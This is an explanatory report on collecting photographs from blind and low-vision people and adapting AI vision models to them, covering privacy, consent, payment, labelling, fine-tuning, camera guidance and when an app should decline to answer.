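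The recordings include the video and speech from calls between BLV users and sighted volunteers, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Partners With Microsoft To Help Train AI Models*, which summarizes an interview with both companies. A single call may therefore contain a question, the view from the phone, a sighted person's answer and the user's attempt to follow advice such as "tilt it up a bit". Neither VizWiz nor ORBIT has this combination, which could be especially useful for training a model to help someone aim the camera.

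The two agreements have different purposes. Microsoft is to use the video to improve descriptions of scenes, and may use it only for training, not for marketing. Microsoft says in *Disability data* that the video contains objects, lighting and framing typical of BLV people's lives. Meta is to use the video for its AI glasses and other accessible technology, but also to improve its models "on a number of general tasks". Its agreement prohibits using the video for marketing or profiling.

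Be My Eyes says that it removes user, account and other personal information from the metadata stored with a video. Personal information can still remain in the recording itself, such as a bank letter in the picture or a name that someone says aloud. The announcements don't describe any screening of the pictures or sound. The companies may do some anyway, but it would be a large job. ORBIT's checkers got through about 100 short videos an hour, so a million videos would take 10,000 hours at that rate, and calls to a volunteer are probably longer than ORBIT's clips.

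Be My Eyes users can opt out of having their videos used for training and keep full access to the app. The app had about 700,000 blind and low-vision users when the company announced the Microsoft agreement, but neither announcement gives the number of recordings the company will share.

Neither announcement reports any effect on a model's accuracy. If Meta's next model does better on BLV people's photographs, the improvement could come from these recordings, from other new data or from a larger model. The companies could measure the recordings' effect by training two copies of a model, one with the recordings and one without, and testing both on pictures from people whose calls were not in the training data. Until someone publishes such a comparison, outsiders can't tell how much the recordings help.

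### Private details in the picture

Blind people may photograph private information without knowing it. A blind person photographing a tin may not know that a bank statement is lying next to it, or that the statement is in the frame, whereas a sighted person would usually notice. The camera can also pick up family photographs on a wall or a face reflected in a television screen.

For VizWiz-Priv, Gurari and colleagues examined 13,626 photographs that earlier work had left out of VizWiz-VQA because they had no question or seemed to contain private information. They found private content in 5,537, or 12% of the photographs in the two datasets combined. Faces made up 76% of the private objects. Private text appeared mostly on loose papers, computer screens and letters.

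Some blind people photograph private content on purpose. Of the 5,537 private photographs, 1,403 had a question, and 62% of those questions were about the private content, such as the number on a new credit card. The 62% covers only the quarter of private photographs that had a question, though the paper's introduction suggests that more than half of all privacy leaks are deliberate. Even so, an app that refused or masked every private picture would fail many people who need answers about that content.

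Before releasing the photographs, the researchers cut out each private area and had software fill the hole with invented content. They also cut holes of the same shapes in photographs without private content. Otherwise, a model could have learned to detect the patches instead of the kinds of scene in which private things appear. This protects people, but nobody can use the dataset to teach a model to read a prescription label.

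Using props avoids this problem. *Disability-First Design and Creation of A Dataset Showing Private Visual Information* (2023), by Sharma and colleagues, introduced BIV-Priv, a dataset for which 26 BLV people photographed props representing 16 kinds of private object, including medical bills, pill bottles and pregnancy tests. They photographed each prop both as the main subject and in the background. Stangl's *Safeguarding Private Visual Information* outlines the project's plan to send out the props with instructions in braille and through a QR code.

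Some photographs still showed real private details, even though the props were meant to keep them out. Before releasing the collection in *BIV-Priv-Seg*, Tseng, Sharma and colleagues (2024) removed every photograph that showed identifying information about the photographer. This was about one in eight, leaving 1,028 of the 1,176 photographs. This is better evidence of accidental capture than the VizWiz figure, which includes things that people meant to show.

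| Collection | What the researchers counted | Share with private details |
|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | Photographs, including deliberate cases | 12% |
| BIV-Priv | Photographs with real details besides the prop | 13% |
| ORBIT-India | Videos | 12% |
| ORBIT-India | Frames | 3.8% |

India and colleagues attribute their 3.8%, which is lower than the figures for VizWiz, to their participants' caution. But neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a photograph is arguably better compared with a whole video. Of the 587 videos, 68 contained private details. The researchers had also asked people to refilm the worst cases. Some participants were certainly careful. One left out her house and car keys, which are among the objects people most often lose, because she worried that the key numbers might be visible.

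The risk to one person grows with every picture. If each photograph has a probability *p* of showing something private, and the photographs are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* photographs does so is

$$
1-(1-p)^n.
$$

If *p* is 12%, someone who sends 20 photographs has a 92% chance of sending at least one that contains something private. Some people's homes and habits carry more risk than others', so the figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a regular user of an app will eventually send something private.

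Software could do some of the checking. Tseng and colleagues tested how well three models found the props in the photographs, and all three did worse than people. The models had the most trouble with small, inconspicuous objects without text, and with recognising that a picture contained no private object. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to measure how many private details they miss before letting them replace human checkers.

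### Opting in or opting out

Be My Eyes uses recordings unless a user objects. Its founder, Hans Jørgen Wiberg, calls it "a moral imperative" that AI models take account of blind people's actual experiences. An opt-out dataset should also be closer to the full range of users than one built from volunteers, who are seldom typical. Volunteers in the first phase of ORBIT, for example, seemed to be older, tech-savvy people who already used AI apps.

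Silence is weak evidence of consent, however. Some users won't have heard about the agreements, and someone who can't see a recording can't easily judge what it would reveal. VizWiz shows that a project can limit itself to people who have agreed and still obtain a lot of data, since two thirds of its questions came from such people. (They may have felt differently about a university project than they would about a large company.)

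For *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri, 2023), 13 blind people took photographs at home with smart glasses and then discussed whether they would share them. Most supported sharing to improve technology and thought the risk of being identified was small. But they were reluctant to let companies use their photographs commercially, even though nearly all of them used apps such as Microsoft's Seeing AI. Some also wanted to know what effect their data had. The Be My Eyes agreements serve a purpose that most participants supported, but they give the data to companies, which participants were wary of. All 13 had volunteered for research, so other blind people may be less willing to share.

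Views also depend on what happens to pictures after the service answers the question. Stangl, Sadjo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 totally blind people about the privacy they expected from visual assistance services. The paper's title, *Dump it, Destroy it, Send it to Data Heaven*, suggests that at least some of them wanted the services to delete their pictures.

The strongest reason to ask people before sharing their recordings is that sharing is hard to undo, whereas someone who has not shared a recording can still do so later. Opting out after sharing can prevent further sharing, but developers have no easy way to remove one recording from a model already trained on it. Recordings in public datasets are also hard to withdraw because other people may already have downloaded copies.

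A yes-or-no choice about sharing photographs also means little if people have no way to inspect them. In *AccessShare* (Kamikubo, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, 2024), ten blind people used a web page that worked with a screen reader to review photographs they had taken at home. Software had labelled each photograph with simple facts, such as whether it was blurred, cut off the object, or showed a hand or a face. Seven of the ten decided to share their photographs, often because they believed the photographs contained nothing worrying. The researchers still found identifying details when they checked by hand.

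Asking for written consent by email worked poorly in that study. Participants preferred to agree aloud during a conversation in which they could ask questions and discuss sharing only some of the pictures. One reviewed the photographs with a family member so they could decide together. A setting in an app doesn't allow for this kind of discussion, and relatives or passers-by who appear in a call have no say in it. An app could come closer to such a discussion by asking at the end of each call whether it may keep the recording, and by describing any faces or documents it had detected.

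### Payment

In the first phase of ORBIT, people who completed the task received a £50 Amazon voucher for 80 videos, or 63 pence per video. In the second phase, the researchers stressed the benefit to the community and replaced the voucher with a £25 donation to charity for 35 videos. This was slightly more per video (71 pence), but several people complained that they wanted the money themselves.

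In the last round, a charity recruited the participants and paid each one the equivalent of £25. These participants sent an average of 31 videos each, compared with 20 in the round with donations. The charity also provided technical support, so payment may explain only part of the difference. Both phases fell far short of their targets, with 48 contributors instead of 100 in the first and 52 instead of 125 in the second, so money alone evidently wasn't enough to get people through such a long task.

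India and colleagues offered participants either 500 rupees (about £5) or six months' use of the app's object-finding feature. Three of the 12 participants had access to the feature, and the researchers interviewed two of them, neither of whom had used it. Recording took an average of three and a half hours, so the cash payment came to about £1.40 an hour. The blind people in the 2023 interview study received $15 an hour. Wages and prices are lower in India, but participants there could still reasonably ask why the researchers valued their time so much less.

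The Be My Eyes announcements don't mention payment to Be My Eyes or its users. The app is free, and its users may benefit if the models improve. But if the recordings also help Meta's models with general tasks, Meta and people who never use the app will benefit too. Paying users for each recording would be fairer in one respect, but it could tempt people who need money to share things they would rather keep private.

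### Who writes the labels

Crowdworkers who labelled VizWiz had to decide what mattered in a picture without being able to ask the person who took it. They were also told to give brief answers, which left little room for details such as a cooking time or a warning on a packet.

The people who filmed videos for ORBIT named their own objects. One named a "radar key", which in Britain opens locked accessible toilets. A sighted annotator would probably have written "key", and the owner would then be unable to search for that particular key. Other participants distinguished a "symbol cane", carried to signal a visual impairment, from a "long cane", used to detect obstacles. Massiceti and colleagues grouped both canes together when they summarised the dataset, but kept the original names in the data.

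The labels owners give their objects can be wrong or misspelled. In the Indian dataset, one person labelled their glasses "lamps" to get around a typing problem with the screen reader, and later asked for a correction. The researchers kept misspellings such as "trofi" and "cain". This preserves how people label things, but the correct spellings "trophy" and "cane" would fail a test that requires an exact match.

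A dataset's categories can also leave out objects that blind people need to recognize. *A Dataset for Crucial Object Recognition in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals' Navigation* (Islam, Kabir and colleagues, 2024) contains 21 videos of people walking outdoors and a list of 90 objects that are crucial for blind and low-vision people when they move around. Annotators who work from such a list are less likely to overlook a small obstacle because it seems unimportant to a sighted person.

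Even a small dataset can take a lot of work to check. ORBIT's checkers watched each video to confirm that it showed the object and nothing private, which took about 36 seconds per video. For the Indian dataset, Gesu India spent 300 hours on 587 videos, or about half an hour on each. She blurred private details instead of rejecting the whole video, and marked every frame in which the object was missing. As a result, the team discarded only one video.

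For BIV-Priv-Seg, two people drew an outline around each private object. Tseng and colleagues compared the outlined areas, *A* and *B*, by dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered:

$$
\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.
$$

If the result was above 0.8, they chose one of the outlines at random. Otherwise, all three annotators looked at the pair and picked the better one. This happened for 15% of the photographs. For VizWiz-Priv, two experts separately examined 250 photographs and agreed on whether anything private was present in 90% of them. Checks like these catch careless work and unclear rules, but they can't reveal something that every sighted annotator overlooks, because two annotators who both write "key" agree perfectly even if both missed the same detail.

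The person who takes the picture can prevent some of these omissions with little effort. VizWiz recorded people's questions but not the names of the objects they photographed, while ORBIT recorded the objects' names but no questions. Researchers collecting new pictures could ask people to say their question aloud when they take the picture, along with the object's name if they know it. A sighted annotator could then check the name against the picture and answer the question.

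## Adapting a model to the photographs

Photographs taken by BLV people take a lot of work to collect and label, so a remedy that needs five of them is worth trying before one that needs 20,000. Remedies also differ in how much access to the model they need. A developer who rents a commercial model can change the prompt but usually not the image encoder, and only developers who train a model from scratch can change its web corpus.

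| Remedy | Photographs from BLV people | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Better descriptions or prompts | None, or a store of past ones with questions | Ordinary use |
| Examples of each object | About five per object | Vectors from the image encoder |
| Fine-tuning | Thousands, with captions or answers | The model's weights |
| Artificially damaged pictures | None in principle, though some methods start from real ones | The model's weights |
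| A different web corpus | None | Training from the start |

### Changing the words

Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP descriptions of objects written by GPT-4, a method that required no photographs. The descriptions narrowed the performance gap between disability objects and ordinary ones, but partly because CLIP did worse on the ordinary objects, by 1.9 percentage points in clean scenes and 1.5 in cluttered ones.

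For models that answer in sentences, past questions can serve a similar purpose. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual* (2025) describes a system that finds similar photographs in VizWiz-LF and shows the model what people asked about them. In one case, the model's description mentioned that no nutritional information was visible on a product, and the user's question turned out to be about sodium. The descriptions anticipated and answered the user's question in 70 of 92 cases. Reviewers preferred them to ordinary descriptions in only 50 of the 92, which could be due to chance unless many of the other 42 were ties.

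Anyone testing such a system on a person should first remove that person's own photographs from the store. The person may have photographed the same box twice, and the system could then succeed just by repeating the earlier question.

### A few examples of each object

In prototype classification, the image encoder turns a few pictures of each object into vectors, and their average becomes the object's prototype. A new picture gets the label of the nearest prototype. If *f*(*x*) is the vector of picture *x*, and object *k* has *n* example pictures *x*ₖ₁ to *x*ₖₙ, the prototype and the predicted label are

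$$
\mathbf{c}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_{ki}),\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_k \lVert f(x)-\mathbf{c}_k\rVert .
$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose three pictures of a guide cane have the vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.5). Their average, (0.8, 0.3), is the cane prototype. Suppose also that the umbrella prototype is (0.3, 0.8). A new picture at (0.6, 0.4) is 0.22 from the cane prototype and 0.50 from the umbrella prototype, so the model labels it "cane".

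Massiceti and colleagues tried adapting CLIP with five pictures of each object. The table compares the results with those from bare labels and from the better of their two ways of using written descriptions.

| | Labels only | Descriptions | Five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability objects, clean scenes | 41.8% | 50.1% | 86.2% |
| Ordinary objects, clean scenes | 58.9% | 57.0% | 88.3% |
| Gap, clean scenes | 17.1 points | 6.9 points | 2.1 points |
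| Disability objects, cluttered scenes | 25.8% | 34.2% | 54.5% |
| Ordinary objects, cluttered scenes | 50.9% | 49.4% | 69.1% |
| Gap, cluttered scenes | 25.1 points | 15.2 points | 14.6 points |

Prototypes don't use CLIP's text encoder, so they don't depend on how well it represents a term like "Victor Reader Stream". Using them nearly closed the gap in clean scenes. In cluttered scenes, the gap was almost the same with five pictures as with descriptions, but the pictures raised accuracy on disability objects by 20 points, a benefit that a developer would miss by looking only at the gap.

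More examples brought no significant gain. Even with 40 per object, disability objects in clutter remained 14 to 15 points behind. One likely reason is that the encoder summarises the whole picture in a single vector. If an umbrella lies next to the cane, the vector might move to (0.5, 0.6), which is closer to the umbrella's prototype. Averaging more examples of the cane would make its prototype more precise but would not change that. Cropping the picture around each object might help more.

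The method also depends on a good encoder. With examples, CLIP versions trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs had a gap nine to ten times as large as versions trained on more than a billion.

### Recognisers that people teach themselves

Developers can't photograph every user's belongings, so some recognisers are trained on pictures that users take themselves. In *People with Visual Impairment Training Personal Object Recognizers* (2017), Kacorri, Kitani and colleagues asked eight blind people to photograph things at home that they would like an app to recognise. In a later lab session, the participants took pictures to train and test their own recognisers. The researchers retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet model on each person's objects. Accuracy exceeded 90% for some participants.

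Many of the chosen objects were hard to tell apart by touch, such as seasoned and unseasoned breadcrumbs. This limits the approach, because people have to know what an object is before they can teach the model to recognize it, and one label read "Pasta sauce, not sure what kind".

To test whether a model can learn to recognise a new user's objects, Massiceti and colleagues trained models on ORBIT videos from 44 users and tested them on 17 others, using some of each test user's clean videos as examples. A prototype model correctly classified 65.2% of frames in clean videos and 50.3% in cluttered ones. A model fine-tuned for each user did slightly better, at 69.5% and 53.7%, but took about 100 times as much computation to personalise. When the researchers trained the prototype model on standard image collections instead of ORBIT, it scored 59.0% on clean videos, so training on videos from other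 blind and low-vision people helped even though they showed different objects.

Microsoft built on this work for Find My Things, a tool in its free Seeing AI app, according to the Microsoft Research Podcast. The user records four short videos of an object, and the phone averages the vectors of 20 frames from each. *Understanding Personalized Accessibility through Teachable AI* (Morrison, Grayson and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took about three seconds on an iPhone 12 Pro. It also reports that on a graphics processor, fine-tuning took 36 seconds, compared with 2 for prototypes, and was one point less accurate.

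Flawed examples worked better than perfect ones. In tests on 158 ORBIT objects, accuracy was 90.5% when every example frame was free of flaws, 96.0% when a fifth of them were both blurred and badly framed, and 97.0% when four fifths were. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to the same flaws appearing in the pictures people take later. An app that rejects every blurred example could therefore make its recogniser worse. Frames in which the object was completely out of view did reduce accuracy, and using more than 20 frames per video lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

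*Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022) reports on software that describes people's own example photographs to them. With its help, 12 blind participants took more varied photographs and fewer that cut off the object.

Everyday use is harder than these tests. In a study with 15 BLV people, Find My Things located an object correctly 72.4% of the time when it was in view and within four metres. People found their object with some help from the app in 71 of 86 searches, or 83%. The researchers excluded another 30 searches because of technical problems, such as a camera covered for a long time. If those count as failures, the success rate is 61%.

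Morrison and colleagues advise against using the tool to distinguish similar things, such as a red marker and a green one, because early models gave wrong answers with high confidence. But many of Kacorri and colleagues' participants wanted to tell similar things apart. A VLM that can read the label is a better choice for distinguishing two tins of soup, while a personal recogniser is better suited to finding a particular set of keys.

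### Fine-tuning on BLV people's photographs

Fine-tuning can adapt a model to many people's photographs at once. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of an older captioning network on VizWiz-Captions. The version trained on MS-COCO had a CIDEr score of 19.4, and the one trained on VizWiz photographs scored 60.5.

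CIDEr rewards shared wording, and training on VizWiz teaches a model how the dataset's crowdworkers wrote, including their stock sentence for pictures they couldn't make out, so the higher score doesn't mean that the second network recognised three times as much. Today's VLMs have also already learned far more than a network trained on MS-COCO, so they have less to gain from training on VizWiz.

For question answering, the clearest figures from before and after adaptation are still those for Gurari and colleagues' early model, which improved mostly by learning when to answer "unanswerable". We can infer little from them about how much a current model would gain.

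Most developers can't afford to retrain every weight of a large model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to some of them. *BLaVe-CoT* (2025), which adapts the VLM BLIP-2 to BLV people's questions in this way, gives the correction to a weight matrix *W* as

$$
\Delta W = BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times d},\quad r\ll d .
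$$

If *d* is 768 and *r* is 16, *B* and *A* contain 24,576 numbers between them, about 4% of the 589,824 in *W*.

In *Eliminating the Quality Paradox in VizWiz Captioning via Data-Centric Curation and PEFT*, Dhiputra and Baita (2026) used LoRA to train 0.5% of the weights of BLIP, a captioning model, on a home graphics card in about 15 hours. On the scale that Yu and colleagues use, BLIP's CIDEr score was 25.7 without fine-tuning and 32.4 after training on the full VizWiz training set. They then removed 16% of the training photographs, mainly because of poor quality or useless captions, and kept only captions that software had classed as good. A model trained on this smaller set scored 44.8.

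The researchers had applied the same filter to the test photographs, removing 1,123 of 7,750, so this result is weaker evidence for cleaning the data than it appears. The older network that Yu and colleagues trained scored 60.5 on the official, unfiltered test set. The two sets of photographs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that BLIP could have learned much more from the data.

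Dhiputra and Baita also report that cleaning removed the effect of blur. The model trained on all the data scored 26.5 on the blurriest third of the photographs and 37.8 on the sharpest. The model trained on the cleaned data scored 42.6 and 44.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. But some of the worst photographs were no longer in the test, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that blur had no effect.

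A more serious problem is that training can teach a model to guess when a photograph is unreadable. For one very blurred photograph, the first model's output was that the quality was too poor to recognise anything, while the second model's was "a close up of a can of progresso soup". Dhiputra and Baita count this as a success, although they describe the crowdworkers' captions for the photograph as uninformative. If sighted people can't confirm the brand, a BLV user shouldn't rely on it either. Removing captions that describe a photograph as unrecognisable also removes the examples from which a model could learn to decline. Labels that name things in unreadable photographs also discourage declining, because they reward guessing.

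Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had. *RobustVisRAG* (2026) warns that retraining all the weights on degraded pictures risks this catastrophic forgetting, while lighter methods have less capacity to learn. With LoRA, a developer can easily restore the original model by removing the correction, but while the correction is in place, it affects the model's answers to every kind of picture.

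### Fine-tuning on better answers

Li and colleagues' PAVE study shows how much the training answers matter. The researchers used AI models to rewrite EgoBlind's reference answers so that they gave directions from the user's position, mentioned hazards and stayed short. Four people checked the rewritten answers against the videos. The researchers fine-tuned three VLMs on 2,389 questions and tested them on 1,091 different ones.

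| | InternVL2.5-8B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | | | |
| No fine-tuning | 54.4% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| Original answers | 55.6% | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| Rewritten answers | 62.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Full PAVE method | 67.0% | 63.8% | 55.6% |
| **Questions about using tools** | | | |
| No fine-tuning | 75.4% | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| Rewritten answers | 60.7% | 54.1% | 55.7% |
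| Full PAVE method | 62.3% | 70.5% | 49.2% |

Training on the original answers added 1 to 2 points, while training on the rewritten ones added 4 to 9. The test answers were also rewritten, so part of the extra gain may come from the model learning what rewritten answers tend to include.

The full method chooses one of three sets of instructions by the first word of the question. "How" and "where", for example, call for directions or steps. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to a question, and an AI judge scores each one for correctness (*C*, 0 or 1) and usefulness to a BLV person (*S*, 0 to 5). The reward is

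$$
R=2C+\frac{S}{5}.
$$

A correct answer scores between 2 and 3 and a wrong one at most 1, so good phrasing can't make up for a wrong answer. This last step added only 0.4 to 0.9 points, or 4 to 10 questions. The choice of instructions added about 3 points for two of the models and nothing for Qwen. A developer with limited time should therefore start with the answers.

PAVE also made answers shorter. Qwen's answers averaged 7.2 tokens (words or parts of words) with PAVE, compared with 14.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Shorter answers take less time to hear through a screen reader.

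All three models got worse at questions about tools and appliances after fine-tuning on the rewritten answers, and two still scored well below their original levels with the full method. Some of the drop may be because the original models' long answers got credit for guesses, but a loss of ability would produce the same scores. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 61 questions, so 10 points is about six answers.

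These adaptations did not fix the models' visual perception. Every model missed a hazard in one clip with severe motion blur. The reinforcement learning step left the vision encoder unchanged, so it could improve how a model used visual information but not the information itself.

### Training on damaged pictures

Software can make any number of flawed copies of an image, and each copy keeps the original's caption or answer. Most of the evidence that training on such copies helps comes from Yu and colleagues, who damaged copies of VizWiz photographs rather than clean web images. They blurred, cropped, rotated or flipped each copy, covered part of it or changed its contrast, choosing the type of damage according to how common each flaw is in VizWiz. One branch of their network learned from the originals and the other from the copies. An extra term in the loss penalised the branches for giving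 different captions to the same scene. CIDEr rose from 60.5 to 62.6.

An earlier attempt by Gurari and colleagues had the opposite effect. When they added a blurred copy of every training photograph, the same kind of network's score fell from 60.5 to 56.2. They suspected that artificial distortions were too unlike real flaws, which fits the weak link between ImageNet-C scores and accuracy on real photographs. But the two studies used different kinds of damage and different networks, so the results don't show which of these caused the opposite outcomes.

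Yu and colleagues' simulated damage isn't very realistic either. Their rotations stop at 45 degrees, while a box photographed on its side needs a 90-degree turn. Their vertical flips produce mirror writing, which someone photographing a label would hardly ever capture.

Better-calibrated confidence may be the more useful gain. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. On the hardest photographs, the new network's calibration error was 44% lower than the old one's. For a bottle of washing-up liquid, the old network produced the caption "green tea" with a confidence of 0.48, and the new one produced "mountain dew soda" with a confidence of 0.31. Both captions are dangerous, but an app that withheld captions with a confidence below 0.4 would have withheld the second.

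This kind of training can still encourage guessing. If cropping removes the word "chowder" from a photo of a tin and the caption stays the same, the model learns to name the soup even when the word isn't visible. Developers could avoid this by checking whether the answer is still legible in the damaged image, and changing the training label to "can't tell" if it isn't.

Newer methods do more than add damaged copies. *CLEAR* (2026) applied 16 kinds of damage at three strengths to 48,000 pictures with questions. It trained the model to answer directly when the original model could still answer, and to generate an image first when it couldn't. *RobustVisRAG* notes that restoring a picture before a model reads it can make the picture look better without keeping its meaning. For example, restoration could make a blurred medicine label show the wrong dose, which would be worse than leaving it blurred.

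*Robust-R1* (2025) instead trains the language part of a small VLM to reason about image damage and leaves the vision encoder unchanged. Its tests use artificially damaged pictures and R-Bench, a benchmark for real-world robustness. A developer would still need to test either method on BLV people's photographs.

### Changing the corpus

Massiceti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, crawling the websites of companies that make assistive devices and IncluSet, a directory of datasets from disabled people. Product pages would probably help a model connect "Victor Reader Stream" with the right object. But they tend to show the whole device, in focus and by itself, so they would help less with recognizing a half-hidden cane in a cluttered hallway.

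A small trial could fine-tune one copy of an existing CLIP model on a few thousand such pictures and another copy on the same number of random web pictures. If the first copy did better on ORBIT's disability objects, especially in cluttered scenes, a larger crawl would be worthwhile.

Another option is to give more weight to rare pictures that the corpus already contains. If only the mix of pictures differs between training and use, the expected loss in use equals a weighted loss on the training data:

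$$
R_q=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right].
$$

If blurred close-ups make up 1% of a corpus and 40% of an app's photographs, each blurred close-up in the corpus gets a weight of 40, and every other picture gets about 0.6.

Weighting can't help with pictures that the filters removed. It also has much the same effect as repeating the rare pictures, so a model may memorise a hundred photographs of guide canes without learning to recognise a new one. With CLIP, another problem is that when two cane pictures with similar captions are in the same batch, training treats each caption as wrong for the other picture. Nobody appears to have tested weighting on BLV people's photographs.

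### Testing on new people

Testing an adapted model on images held out of training, the usual check, can overstate the improvement when the same person's photographs are in both the training and test sets. Those photographs may show the same kitchen table and be taken with the same phone, held the same way. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time before fine-tuning. Afterwards it scores 75% on new photographs by people in the training data but 64% on photographs by other people, so a new user can expect a gain of 4 points rather than 15.

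Testers should therefore keep all data from some people out of training, as ORBIT does. For a personal recogniser, the test users must supply examples of their own objects, but the test pictures should come from different videos, preferably made on another day. VizWiz doesn't identify its users, so this kind of test needs a new dataset that gives each person an anonymous code.

The same held-out people can help to detect each of the ways in which adaptation fails:

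| Possible failure | What to compare before and after adaptation |
|---|---|
| Loss of general ability | Accuracy on their sharp photographs and on kinds of question absent from the training data, along with a standard general test |
| Overfitting to one app's old photographs | The gain on VizWiz and the gain on recent photographs by people who use other apps and phones |
| Guessing | How often the model names something when their photograph doesn't show the answer |

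If accuracy rises by 10 points on VizWiz and 2 on the recent photographs, most of the improvement is specific to VizWiz. The guessing test should also include readable photographs, since a model that declines every question would otherwise pass.

Average accuracy can hide large differences between users. With prototypes, accuracy on ORBIT's cluttered videos was about 50% overall but only 25% for some users. Morrison and colleagues suggest also reporting how much results vary between users and how well the model works for the worst-served user.

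The number of people limits how small a difference a test can detect. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for 17 people has a margin of error of nearly 8 points. Testing the original and adapted models on the same people helps, because the comparison then depends on how much each person's accuracy changes. If those changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin of error for the average change is about 2.6 points.

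## Helping when the picture is taken and answered

Apps can also help without any change to the model's training, by guiding the user in taking the picture, declining to answer, repairing the picture or passing the question to a person. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 people who used screen readers and at least one AI tool regularly, more than 80% of whom had a degree. These users already have trouble, so beginners may have more.

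Of the 86 respondents, 49 (57%, or 67% of those who answered the question) said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a product described. Most respondents (63%) needed two or three photos, and 48% took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. When a tool rejected a photo, only six people were very or extremely confident that they knew why.

Seeing AI beeps to help people move an object or barcode into view. Fourteen respondents were positive about the beeps and 27 had mixed or negative views. One called it "a game of hot and cold". Others found it hard to hold their hands steady, or said the beeps made them fit the whole object into the picture when they needed only a small part of it.

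After a person takes a photo, Be My AI comments on it and may suggest taking another or calling a volunteer. Of the 47 people who commented on this advice, 26 liked it. The other 21 often said that it didn't explain how to fix the problem. Respondents rated Be My AI above Seeing AI for helping them notice blur (2.9 against 2.3 out of 4), but gave both low scores for helping them notice a hand in the way (2.3 and 1.8).

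### Guiding the camera

To guide someone, an app first has to find the object. A detector draws a box around it, and the app compares the centre of the box with the centre of the picture. If the picture is *W* pixels wide, the centre of the box is at *x*, and the camera's horizontal field of view is *φ*, the angle that the phone needs to turn is

$$
\theta=\arctan\!\left(2d\tan\frac{\varphi}{2}\right),\qquad d=\frac{x}{W}-\frac12 .
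$$

Suppose the picture is 1,000 pixels wide and the box around a tin runs from 640 to 940. Its centre is at 790, so *d* is 0.29. With a field of view of 70 degrees, the phone has to turn about 22 degrees to the right. Few people could turn a phone by exactly that much, so an app would more likely say "turn right" until the angle is small, or beep faster as it shrinks. If the box touches the edge of the picture, part of the object is probably cut off, and the app can tell the person to step back. For a sheet of paper, software can look for the four straight edges and check that all the corners are in view.

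The instruction also has to make clear whether to move the phone or the object. If the tin is too far to the right in the frame, the person should turn the phone right, but if they are holding the tin, they could move it left instead.

Guided Frame, a feature of Google's Pixel phones, gives spoken cues and vibrations, then takes the photo automatically once the subject is in position. According to Google's *Use accessibility features with your Camera app*, it recognises faces, pets, food, drinks, documents and vehicles, and works best with a single subject. The list doesn't include guide canes or medicine packets. Detectors also learn from collections of pictures, so guidance may be weakest for objects that are rare on the web.

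The app needs to take account of the question as well as centre the object, because the answer may be on the back. Older models were poor at this. *VIAssist* (2024) gives the example of a photograph that missed a street sign, where a model's advice was "If the text is higher up, raise the camera". A person who can't see the sign has no way to follow that advice.

*Right this way* (2024) introduced a test of whether models can identify which way to move the camera. The correct direction was left in 38.5% of cases and right in 29.6%, so a model that always chose left would be correct more than a third of the time. The paper also notes that the original question can get lost when a user has to take another photo and ask again.

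Live video lets the user hear advice while still holding the phone in position. On 1 October 2026, Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its voice assistant Gemini Live, for Android phones. It can give spoken instructions to "pan slowly to the right, tilt downward, or step back", according to Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026), which quotes Google's launch post. Google developed it with Aira, and more than 1,000 Aira testers tried the model. The number of testers doesn't show how often people end up with a readable label or how long it takes them.

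Find My Things helped people locate their belongings, and software that described people's own example photographs led them to cut off fewer objects. Neither study tested whether guidance leads to more correct answers from a VLM. Researchers could test this by asking people to photograph the same packets with and without guidance, in random order, and comparing the correct answers and the time taken, since a five-point gain in accuracy may not justify doubling the time it takes to identify a tin of soup.

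### When to decline

If the photo still doesn't show the answer, the app should decline to give one. A simple method is to set a confidence threshold, below which the app withholds the model's answer. Prakash and colleagues calculate confidence from the probabilities that the model gives to the *N* tokens of its answer:

$$
c=\exp\!\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).
$$

This average can be high even when the model is unsure of an important word. Suppose a model describes a tin in eleven tokens. Ten have a probability of 0.98, but the token for the variety has a probability of only 0.2, because five soups seem equally likely. The confidence is still 0.85. A threshold on the probability of the least certain important word would catch this case better.

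The next table shows the trade-off for an invented set of 100 photographs. The last two columns show scores with 1 point added for each right answer and either 1 or 10 points subtracted for each wrong one.

| Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Share of answers wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 72 | 28 | 28% | 44 | −208 |
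| 0.5 | 85 | 69 | 16 | 19% | 53 | −91 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 58 | 7 | 11% | 51 | −12 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 18 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents five errors but withholds 20 right answers. That is a bad bargain for soup and probably a good one for medicine. If an error costs *k* times as much as a right answer is worth, answering is worthwhile only when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

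$$
p-k(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{k}{1+k}.
$$

The threshold is 0.5 for *k* = 1 and 0.91 for *k* = 10. An app could therefore use different thresholds depending on what the person asks about.

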